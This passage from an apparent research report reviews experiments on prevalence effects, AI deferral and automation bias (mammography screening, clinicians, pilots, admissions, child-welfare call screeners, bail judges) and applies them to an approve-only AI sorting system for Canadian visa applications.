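These results apply in reverse to a review queue. When AI clears normal cases, bad ones become a larger share of the queue, so reviewers should catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. That may be a good trade in cancer screening, where a false alarm usually leads to more tests and a miss can be fatal. In a visa office, more false alarms mean that officers refuse more sound applicants.

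### When concepts widen or narrow

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. As the researchers gradually reduced that share to 6%, people's concept of blue widened, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

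The effect also appeared in a task much closer to casework, in which 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause it. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

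Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse, which is the direction relevant to a review queue. When they increased the share of dots at the blue end from 6% to 50%, people became less likely to call an in-between dot blue. If officers behaved this way, they would find a borderline application more acceptable in a queue full of weak ones, and would refuse fewer sound applicants. The reversed test involved only 22 students and coloured dots, so it is weak evidence about visa decisions.

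Which way people shift seems to depend on whether they learn the right answers. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot task, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People who were told after each dot whether they were right called fewer dots blue, as in the search experiments, while people without feedback called more dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they are saying "blue" and compensate, while those with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become stricter. In a second experiment, which used shapes, people who started with feedback mostly kept their stricter standard after it stopped.

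Visa officers get almost no feedback of this kind. The dot experiments therefore suggest that a queue with a higher share of refusable cases might make them more lenient. But officers can also reason about why a case was sent to them, which pushes them towards refusal. Caruso and colleagues note that in visual search, withholding feedback has tended to weaken the usual effect without reversing it. The experiments do not show which influence would be stronger in an immigration office.

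Experiments by Levari and colleagues give some reason to doubt that training alone can hold a standard steady. The researchers warned some people that blue dots would become rarer, told others to stay consistent, and offered some of those a chance at a $10 bonus for doing so. Every group's standard still shifted. The tasks were quick and abstract, and an officer with written criteria may do better, but people trying to apply the same standard can drift without noticing.

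An immigration office could look for such a drift in its own records by running the sorting rule on old applications, picking out those it would have queued, and comparing their refusal rate with that of similar applications after the launch. Comparing the officers' overall refusal rates before and after the launch would be misleading, because the software removes so many sound applications from the pile. In the worked example, the reviewer refuses about 12% of the full pile and, with the same criterion, would refuse about 23% of the queue, so a rise from 12% to 23% would not be evidence that the officers had changed their criterion. With the best criterion for the queue, the figure would be about 46%.

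### The MASAI trial

Sorted work can also go very well. The strongest evidence is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

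Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

| Result | With software | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
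| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its goal of showing that the new method was not meaningfully worse. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the rise in the share of cancers caught probably was not (p = 0.031). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, while screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

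The radiologists and software together were better at telling women with cancer from healthy women, because they caught more cancers without clearing a smaller share of the healthy. If the radiologists had only lowered their criterion for recall, they would also have recalled more healthy women. The trial tested the sorting and the marks on the images as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. False alarms could also have risen among healthy women with a score of 10 while the overall rate stayed the same, just as the risk to people in the queue can't be seen from the totals in the visa example.

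MASAI differs from one-directional authority because the software could not clear anyone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the sorting decided only which ones got a second reader. The second radiologist looked at the same image as the software, so the same evidence could be counted twice, but the riskiest cases also got another human reading. Women whom the radiologists recalled could have further tests before any cancer diagnosis, and the researchers could count the cancers that screening had missed. A visa refusal, by contrast, ends the application, and the office cannot count its mistaken refusals.

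## What reviewers infer from being handed a case

Reviewers may conclude just from being handed a case that it is difficult or that something is wrong with it. Researchers who design sorting systems have mostly assumed that reviewers don't do this and judge the case as they would without AI. Experiments have found otherwise, but their results differ on whether the effect helps or harms.

### How researchers usually evaluate deferral

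Deferral, also called selective prediction or abstention, is when a model withholds its answer and leaves a case to a person. In the standard design, according to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), the model decides some cases alone and a person decides the rest. One-directional authority is a version of this design in which the model may decide a case only if its answer is favourable. In a looser design, a person decides every case and the model withholds its advice on some.

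For the standard design, accuracy has two parts:

system accuracy = (share of cases the model keeps × its accuracy on them) + (share it defers × people's accuracy on them)

The easy way to estimate people's accuracy is to look up answers they have already given. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system like this for photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which volunteers had already labelled. Many of these photographs are empty because heat or wind set off the camera. A model scored each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal, and the system deferred those with scores in a middle range. The researchers chose that range by testing many possibilities, using the volunteers' old labels as the human answers.

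A single volunteer judged 96.1% of the photographs correctly, and the model judged 97.2% correctly. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have reached 99.4%. With the chosen range, the system deferred about 1% of photographs. The model was correct on 97.8% of the photographs it kept but only 57.7% of those it deferred, so it was passing on the ones it was more likely to get wrong. The researchers estimated that people would need at most three hours a month to review the deferred photographs, compared with about 300 hours to review them all.

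All of this assumes that a person who receives a deferred photograph answers as the volunteers did. But the volunteers were labelling ordinary batches, with no model choosing what they saw, so their stored answers can't show what people do when they know a model has passed them a photograph.

### Telling people that the model deferred

To find out, Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online. The participants learned about the photographs and the model, practised on ten examples, and then judged 80 photographs. The model had deferred all 80, but the researchers didn't tell the participants this. Instead, they showed one of four messages with each photograph, so that every participant saw each message 20 times. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

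| Message shown with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

People did best when they learned only that the model had deferred, improving by 3.5 percentage points over no message. This difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues think people realised that the photograph was probably difficult and concentrated harder. They did not measure this, and suggested that later studies record how long people take.

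Showing the model's prediction made people less accurate. The researchers picked the photographs so that the model was wrong about half of them. On those, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing and below the 50.6% under the other messages.

Seeing a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Correct predictions could change fewer answers because people who saw no message already agreed with the model on about 70% of the photographs it had got right, but on only 45% of those it had got wrong. The influence of the predictions is a form of anchoring, separate from the effect of knowing that the model deferred.

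The participants knew about the model even when they saw no message, so the experiment compares ways of presenting a deferral rather than work with and without AI. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the deferral message. But Bondi and colleagues doubted that their specific results would hold for other data types, uses or levels of expertise.

### Withholding wrong predictions from clinicians

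A medical experiment that did include cases without AI had a more worrying result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients described in short written cases. All the patients were in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). A patient can have any combination of these or none, and each has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three separate decisions for every patient.

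Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with a model that scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the researchers replaced the scores most likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you". They used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, so that the results would depend on how clinicians reacted and not on how well a model can detect its own errors.

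Clinicians in this second group had to confirm what a deferral meant before they could continue, by selecting a statement that the tool might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

The table covers only the conditions for which the model's predictions were mostly wrong.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
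|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. The remaining drop in accuracy, from 62% to 55%, could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments was probably a real effect (p < 0.05), and Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat these patients may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily.

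If the clinicians had simply become stricter about whom to treat, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments. They did not, which suggests they became worse at telling who needed treatment. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure, since the plausible range for unneeded treatments runs from 19% to 68%. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey may also explain some of the missed treatments.

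Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Despite the check, clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean the model had not found the condition. Or the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia already has an explanation for the patient's breathing trouble, and may not look for another.

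Experience with similar tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was only 2 points higher, and their accuracy returned to what it was without AI. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians. Medical training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by about 10 points both for physicians and for physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

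### Why the results differ

The number of answers each case needs probably matters a lot. Each photograph needed only one, so when the model deferred and showed no prediction, people had no other output from it to consider. The clinicians had to interpret a missing score alongside others they could see.

The participants also differed in how much more effort they could make. Bondi and colleagues paid members of the public a flat £7 to look for animals in photographs, where they were often distant or hidden, and a hint that a photograph was hard may have made people look again. Clinicians reading a patient's history and test results were probably concentrating already. They rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, but were no more accurate than they had been without AI.

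The studies also measured different things. Bondi and colleagues' main result is for overall accuracy, which can rise even if one type of error becomes more common. Jabbour and colleagues found the problem by counting missed and unneeded treatments separately.

Some of the benefit of deferral may not depend on what people infer. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports that Hemmer and colleagues found people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. If those who didn't know also improved, the choice of cases must explain at least part of the gain.

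A visa officer makes one main decision, about eligibility, like the people judging photographs, but is a professional, like the clinicians. If officers respond to a forwarded file by reading it more carefully, applicants benefit. But careful reading takes time, and internal Canadian figures suggest an average of under two minutes per application. If officers instead treat the missing approval as a mild sign against the applicant, they will refuse more people.

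### "Unsure" and "not approved"

Neither experiment tested a system that can only approve. Bondi and colleagues' model classified photographs itself when they clearly showed an animal or were clearly empty, and deferred only when it was unsure. An approve-only system forwards clearly bad cases as well as unclear ones, so a forwarded case gives the reviewer more reason for suspicion.

Suppose an office receives 100 applications. Sixty are clearly sound, 20 clearly merit refusal, and 20 are unclear, of which half merit refusal. If the software could both approve and refuse, it would send officers only the unclear files, and 50% of those would merit refusal. If it could only approve, it would also send the 20 clear refusals, and 30 of the 40 files, or 75%, would merit refusal.

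Once an officer has seen that a file is unclear, the chance that it merits refusal is 50% under both systems. But an officer who also holds the routing against the applicant, the double-counting described earlier, will be harsher under the approve-only system.

Reviewers can learn something about the answer from being handed a case, even when the model defers only because it is unsure. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods could defer about a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A radiologist would therefore be right to suspect a collapsed lung more when an X-ray is deferred, even if the message is worded neutrally.

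This is a problem for IRCC, which trains officers to understand that the lack of an automatic approval is no reason to refuse. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had confirmed something very similar minutes before they began missing more treatments. The message they saw was meant to be neutral, whereas a file that an approve-only system forwards is, on average, more likely to merit refusal. Officers have longer to get used to their system than clinicians had in a 20-minute survey, and the results for experienced clinicians give some hope that this helps. But officers may learn less from practice if they rarely find out which refusals were mistaken.

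### Experiments closer to an approve-only queue

The closest thing to a test is a fact-checking experiment by economists. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and 65% of the statements were. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the experiment in 2024, estimated the chance that each statement was true.

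In one version, the software judged the statements it was confident were true or false. People judged the rest without seeing its estimates, but the researchers told them that 57% of these statements were true. Of the final answers, 74.7% were correct, compared with 68.9% when people judged everything without AI and about 73% when the software judged everything. The researchers estimate that a mid-2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would leave people far fewer statements to judge, and that their help would barely raise accuracy above that of the software alone.

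Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the software could settle statements only as true, which closely resembles an approve-only system. The software would settle a statement whenever it estimated the chance of truth at above 58%, and people would judge the rest. Using stored answers from people working without AI, the researchers estimated that people would get 61.2% of the remaining statements right. When they allowed for people adjusting to the new mix of statements, the estimate rose to 65.3%. The usual method of evaluation, which relies on the stored answers, would therefore underestimate people's accuracy by about four points.

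The adjustment helps because someone who still expected about two-thirds of the statements to be true would accept too many false ones. But the higher figure depends on people knowing how many of the remaining statements are true, which a visa officer would have to guess. It also measures only overall accuracy, which can improve while wrongful refusals rise, as in the earlier visa example.

Participants in this experiment also had an advantage that many officers lack. They could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and their assessments were only weakly related to the model's. Knowing which statements the software had left to them therefore gave them mostly new information. An officer who reads the same file as the software is more likely to count the same evidence twice. In the photograph experiment, for instance, people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same images.

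Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies, which a model had deferred, into smooth and not smooth. The researchers did not tell people how many of each to expect or whether their answers were right, so people had to guess the mix. They recognised 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the galaxies were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were.

People may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided sets, the longer they had repeated an answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. The researchers consider this explanation tentative, but it fits the earlier experiments in which people without feedback called more dots blue as blue dots became rare.

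This suggests that the harm in a review queue depends on how far reviewers' expectations are from the actual share of files that merit refusal. IRCC says that officers approve most of the visitor-record applications its software forwards. A new officer who assumed that about half of those files merited refusal might look too hard for reasons to refuse. In a queue where most files merit refusal, the same assumption could make the officer too lenient.

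Deferral can also change how people treat the cases the software does answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. Some had an AI adviser that always made a recommendation. Others had one that displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. Both groups then received equally sound advice on the last two.

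People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted that later advice 53.3% of the time if the adviser had sometimes withheld advice, and 38.2% of the time if it had always given it. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues had told people that the selective adviser would give advice when it was likely to help, which may have made the confident participants take it more seriously. Visa officers know that the software leaves the doubtful files to them, so they could come to trust automatic approvals for a similar reason. That would make lax admissibility checks more likely, a risk that IRCC's peer reviewers warned about.

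## Scores and flags shown with the case

Many reviewers, including Canada's work-permit officers, see additional information with a case, such as a risk tier, a score, a highlighted concern or a draft reason for refusal.

Suppose the software flags a gap in a visa applicant's work history. The officer makes an omission error if they miss a forged bank letter because the software didn't flag it. Refusing the visa because of the gap, when it is only a misread date, is a commission error. In a queue where software can only approve, following a wrong flag therefore tends to produce a wrongful refusal. An omission error can lead to a wrongful approval or a wrongful refusal, because an officer can overlook a favourable document as easily as a forged one.

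Anchoring and delegated effort can both lead to these errors. An anchored officer reads the whole file but gives the software's score too much weight, while an officer who delegates the effort hardly reads the file because they assume the software has already processed it. Hiding the score does little to help an officer who has no time to read the file.

### Monitoring with and without an automated aid

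Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation, where computers had taken over much of pilots' monitoring work. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did flight-like tasks on a computer. According to Aviation Today (2000), the study appeared in a journal in November 1999 and was the first to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

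Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. Meanwhile, they watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

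The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted. The percentages in the table come from the averages in Skitka's report.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt (6): share missed | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong prompt (6): share of prompts followed | 65% | No prompts to follow |
| Correct prompt (88): share handled correctly | 94% | 82% |
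| All 100: share handled correctly | 89% | 84% |

The aid improved performance overall because it was right 88 times out of 100. A manager who looked only at total performance would keep it, and would be right to if every error were equally serious. But the students without the aid caught nearly all of the events that its users missed, so those events were easy to notice for anyone looking.

On average, the students with the aid thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong prompts. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. These results are better explained by students leaving effort to the aid than by excessive trust in it, although a correlation among 39 students is weak evidence.

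Trained pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs that would confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Asking reviewers how they use a score may therefore reveal little about how they actually use it.

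The argument for one-directional authority depends partly on having a person who answers for each refusal. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in pilots trained on computerised cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Either way, putting an officer's name on a refusal does not guarantee that the officer checked the file.

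### Failing to look

Skitka also tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error, nor did telling students that they must verify every prompt or adding the word "Verify" to the prompts.

Only explaining the two errors and how to avoid them led students to follow fewer wrong prompts. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training. It did not reduce omission errors. These results suggest that training for reviewers, such as IRCC's work-permit officers, works better if it describes the mistake than if it only forbids it, but even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong prompts.

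People might follow a wrong prompt because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look at it and trust the computer more. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which they are flying a two-engine plane, hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in one engine, but the gauges show that the other is failing. The students chose which engine to turn off 18 times, each time with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

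Students who read the scenario showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car gave the same result. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check their instruments, rather than checking them and dismissing the readings. The evidence is indirect because students reading a scenario didn't have to hold a joystick steady or find the gauges.

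If the same is true of casework, the layout of a file matters a great deal. An officer would probably judge the file well if the software's flag appeared beside the document that resolves it, but might never find that document if it were on page 60.

### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

Unlike the students in the simulator, doctors have years of training in the judgement that the software is meant to support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

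The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The details of their experience come from the article *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings*.

| Experience of reading mammograms | Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| About 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| More than a decade | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

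Beginners did almost as well as radiologists with more than ten years' practice when the software's suggestions were correct, but noticeably worse when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital with a fairly reliable system could therefore have trouble telling which radiologists were judging the images themselves and which were accepting the software's answer.

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still rated only 45.5% of these mammograms correctly, and that figure is rough because the group had only five people. The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the study does not show how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. Some of those may have been harder than the rest, though that could hardly explain a fall from 80% to 20%. The radiologists may also have learned to trust the system from the ten correct suggestions at the start.

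AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow an AI-suggested category that was too high, and that they were less confident in their own ratings. Such an error is like a wrong flag on a visa file, since both push the reviewer towards the unwelcome decision.

Wrong predictions did less damage among the clinicians Jabbour and colleagues tested than among the radiologists. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since a clinician deciding whether to treat is more likely to be right by luck than a radiologist choosing among several categories. The software also gave the radiologists a finished answer they could adopt, whereas the clinicians had to turn scores into a decision. A draft reason for refusal is closer to the finished answer.

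### How far a number pulls

When the judgement is itself a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves it. They often use a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change the person's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted the AI's estimate.

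Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI gave it about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 is generally sensible if the advice is independent of the person's own estimate, because averaging the two estimates partly cancels their errors. Averaging helps less when both estimates rest on the same evidence, as a visa officer's judgement and a score calculated from the same file largely do.

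Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first did this without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. In each round, they had limited time for half the images.

The experts were more accurate on average with the AI. Its estimate influenced their final answer almost as much as their own earlier estimate did. Time pressure increased its influence, though their own estimate still counted for slightly more. In about 7% of the assessments, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields found such switches at rates of 6% to 11%.

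Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but the resulting answers were further from the truth. Visa officers seem to have little time for each application, so a wrong score may lead them to make larger errors than they would if unhurried, though perhaps not more often.

Experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been confident when working alone. They relied on it more if they felt confident while using it. So a reviewer's confidence in a decision made with a score on the screen is a poor sign that the decision was independent.

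All of these experts judged the images alone first, so the experiment shows how far their answers moved but not whether judging first protected them. They also had two weeks to forget their answers. A proper test of the order would randomly assign experts either to see the AI's estimate from the start or to commit to an answer first.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives one reason to expect the order to matter. It compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. They seldom switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice (9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other). Both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

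The radiologists, by contrast, saw a suggestion from the start and made far more errors when it was wrong. Committing to an answer first may explain some of that gap, but the tasks and the people were so different that this is only a guess. Rejecting good advice is also a mistake, and an officer who dismissed a correct warning about a forged document would approve someone who should have been refused. *What is Human in Judgment?* tested only how people responded to advice they received, so it provides no evidence about omission errors.

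### When correcting the software takes work

Reviewers may also accept a suggestion because changing it is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correction takes extra effort, but the experiment's full results are more mixed.

In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that AI had supposedly taken from it, and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half the participants also had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

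People who had to supply the right figure let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for people who didn't have to, but about the same once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people less likely to object (a shift in criterion, in signal detection theory) without clearly changing how well they told right figures from wrong ones.

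Even when only a person can refuse an application, the amount of work each decision takes can protect or harm the applicant. An officer who can approve with a click but has to write out reasons for a refusal has less work to do by approving, which favours the applicant. The extra work counts against the applicant when the software has already drafted the refusal and the officer has to explain an approval.

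Participants caught 82% of figures with a typing error and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category in the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. People who review software in this way are good proofreaders. But judging whether a visa applicant will go home on time requires interpretation, and an officer cannot do it by comparing two numbers.

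A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference, and it didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. The second result casts some doubt on the idea that the ten correct suggestions at the start made the radiologists trusting. People with unfavourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it, but Beck and colleagues measured these views for fewer than half of the participants.

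### Admissions officers who were not swayed

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the other studies of experts in their own field found much weaker evidence of bias. The mammogram experiment is a clear exception, so expertise and a realistic task do not always prevent automation bias.

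The largest experiment on real decisions was in the admissions office of a highly selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well but were trained on slightly different past data. Each model gave a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

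The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, or 14,305 people. These applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of their two scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the two scores had no consistent effect either.

The experiment rules out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the experiment cannot exclude an effect that makes admission about a quarter more likely, by raising the chance from 4% to 5%.

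Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have largely ignored the scores, or may have used them while treating small differences as unimportant. The admissions office presented the score as a rough guide to where officers might direct their attention. No applicant advanced or was eliminated because of it, and officers had recommendation letters that the models had not used. So the experiment is good evidence that a score need not sway experienced staff who have other information and broad discretion. A visa officer's queue is different because it contains only files that the software did not approve.

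### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence that people can resist a wrong score in real work. Call screeners there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. The tool labelled some of the riskiest reports "mandatory", and screeners could leave those uninvestigated only with a supervisor's approval.

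A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made.

The screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterwards their choices followed the scores more closely. They also were not misled by many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, because the county offered services to more than half of the families in the underscored reports they investigated, compared with 15% for the other investigated reports in that range.

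Screeners were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top band of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable tendency to correct these errors. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were therefore somewhat more willing to overrule the label when it was wrong, even though this meant going to a supervisor, but they still investigated most of the mislabelled families.

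The screeners were better at catching scores that would have let a child at risk go unnoticed than scores that exposed a family to an unnecessary investigation. A visa applicant with a sound case needs an officer to correct the second kind of error, where the software has treated someone too harshly.

The study looked back at past decisions and did not assign the errors at random, and most of the errors were small. But its subjects were professionals dealing with real families, and other research supports its favourable findings about them. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the same county in which screeners reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% the algorithm alone would have produced. However, they also cite an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

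De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did well. They had heard the call, which the tool did not use. They could look up the family's records directly, and those records were correct even when the fault had corrupted the tool's version. They had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to decide without a score.

Many reviewers have none of these advantages. A Canadian visa officer mostly reads the same application that the software has processed, often with no interview to compare it with. A newly hired officer may never have assessed applications that software hadn't already sorted.

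## The cost of disagreeing: evidence from bail courts

An officer may believe that an application deserves approval and still refuse it, because if the applicant later breaks the rules, someone may ask why the officer approved a person the software had not. This worry about the personal consequences of a mistake is different from anchoring, which changes what the officer believes about the applicant.

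The best evidence on this comes from American courts, where judges decide whether an arrested person must pay money, called bail, to leave jail before trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new offence. Some also give a recommendation based on the score.

### When a recommendation raises the stakes

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who can release or jail a defendant. Suppose jailing someone who would have caused no trouble does harm *a*, and releasing someone who then causes trouble does harm *b*. To minimise expected harm, the judge should release anyone whose chance of causing trouble is at most *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, that limit is 50%.

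The model then adds an extra loss, Δ, which the judge suffers only after releasing someone against a recommendation to jail, and only if the release goes wrong. When the software recommends jail, the rule becomes:

release if chance of trouble ≤ *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + Δ)

If *a* and *b* are both 1 and Δ is 2, a bad release against the software's advice costs the judge three times as much as any other mistake, and the limit falls from 50% to 25%. The judge will now jail a defendant with a 40% chance of causing trouble, despite believing that release is probably right. (The model allows a similar penalty for wrongly jailing someone whom the software recommended releasing.)

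McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a judge and a program that each have a different clue about the defendant. Each clue is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the defendant will cause trouble if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The program recommends jail when its own number is above 0.5. The table shows what their formulas give for 3,200 defendants, half of whom would cause trouble.

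| Situation | Harmless defendants jailed | Troublesome defendants released | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Recommendation, no extra loss | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Recommendation, Δ = 2 | 325 | 125 | 450 |

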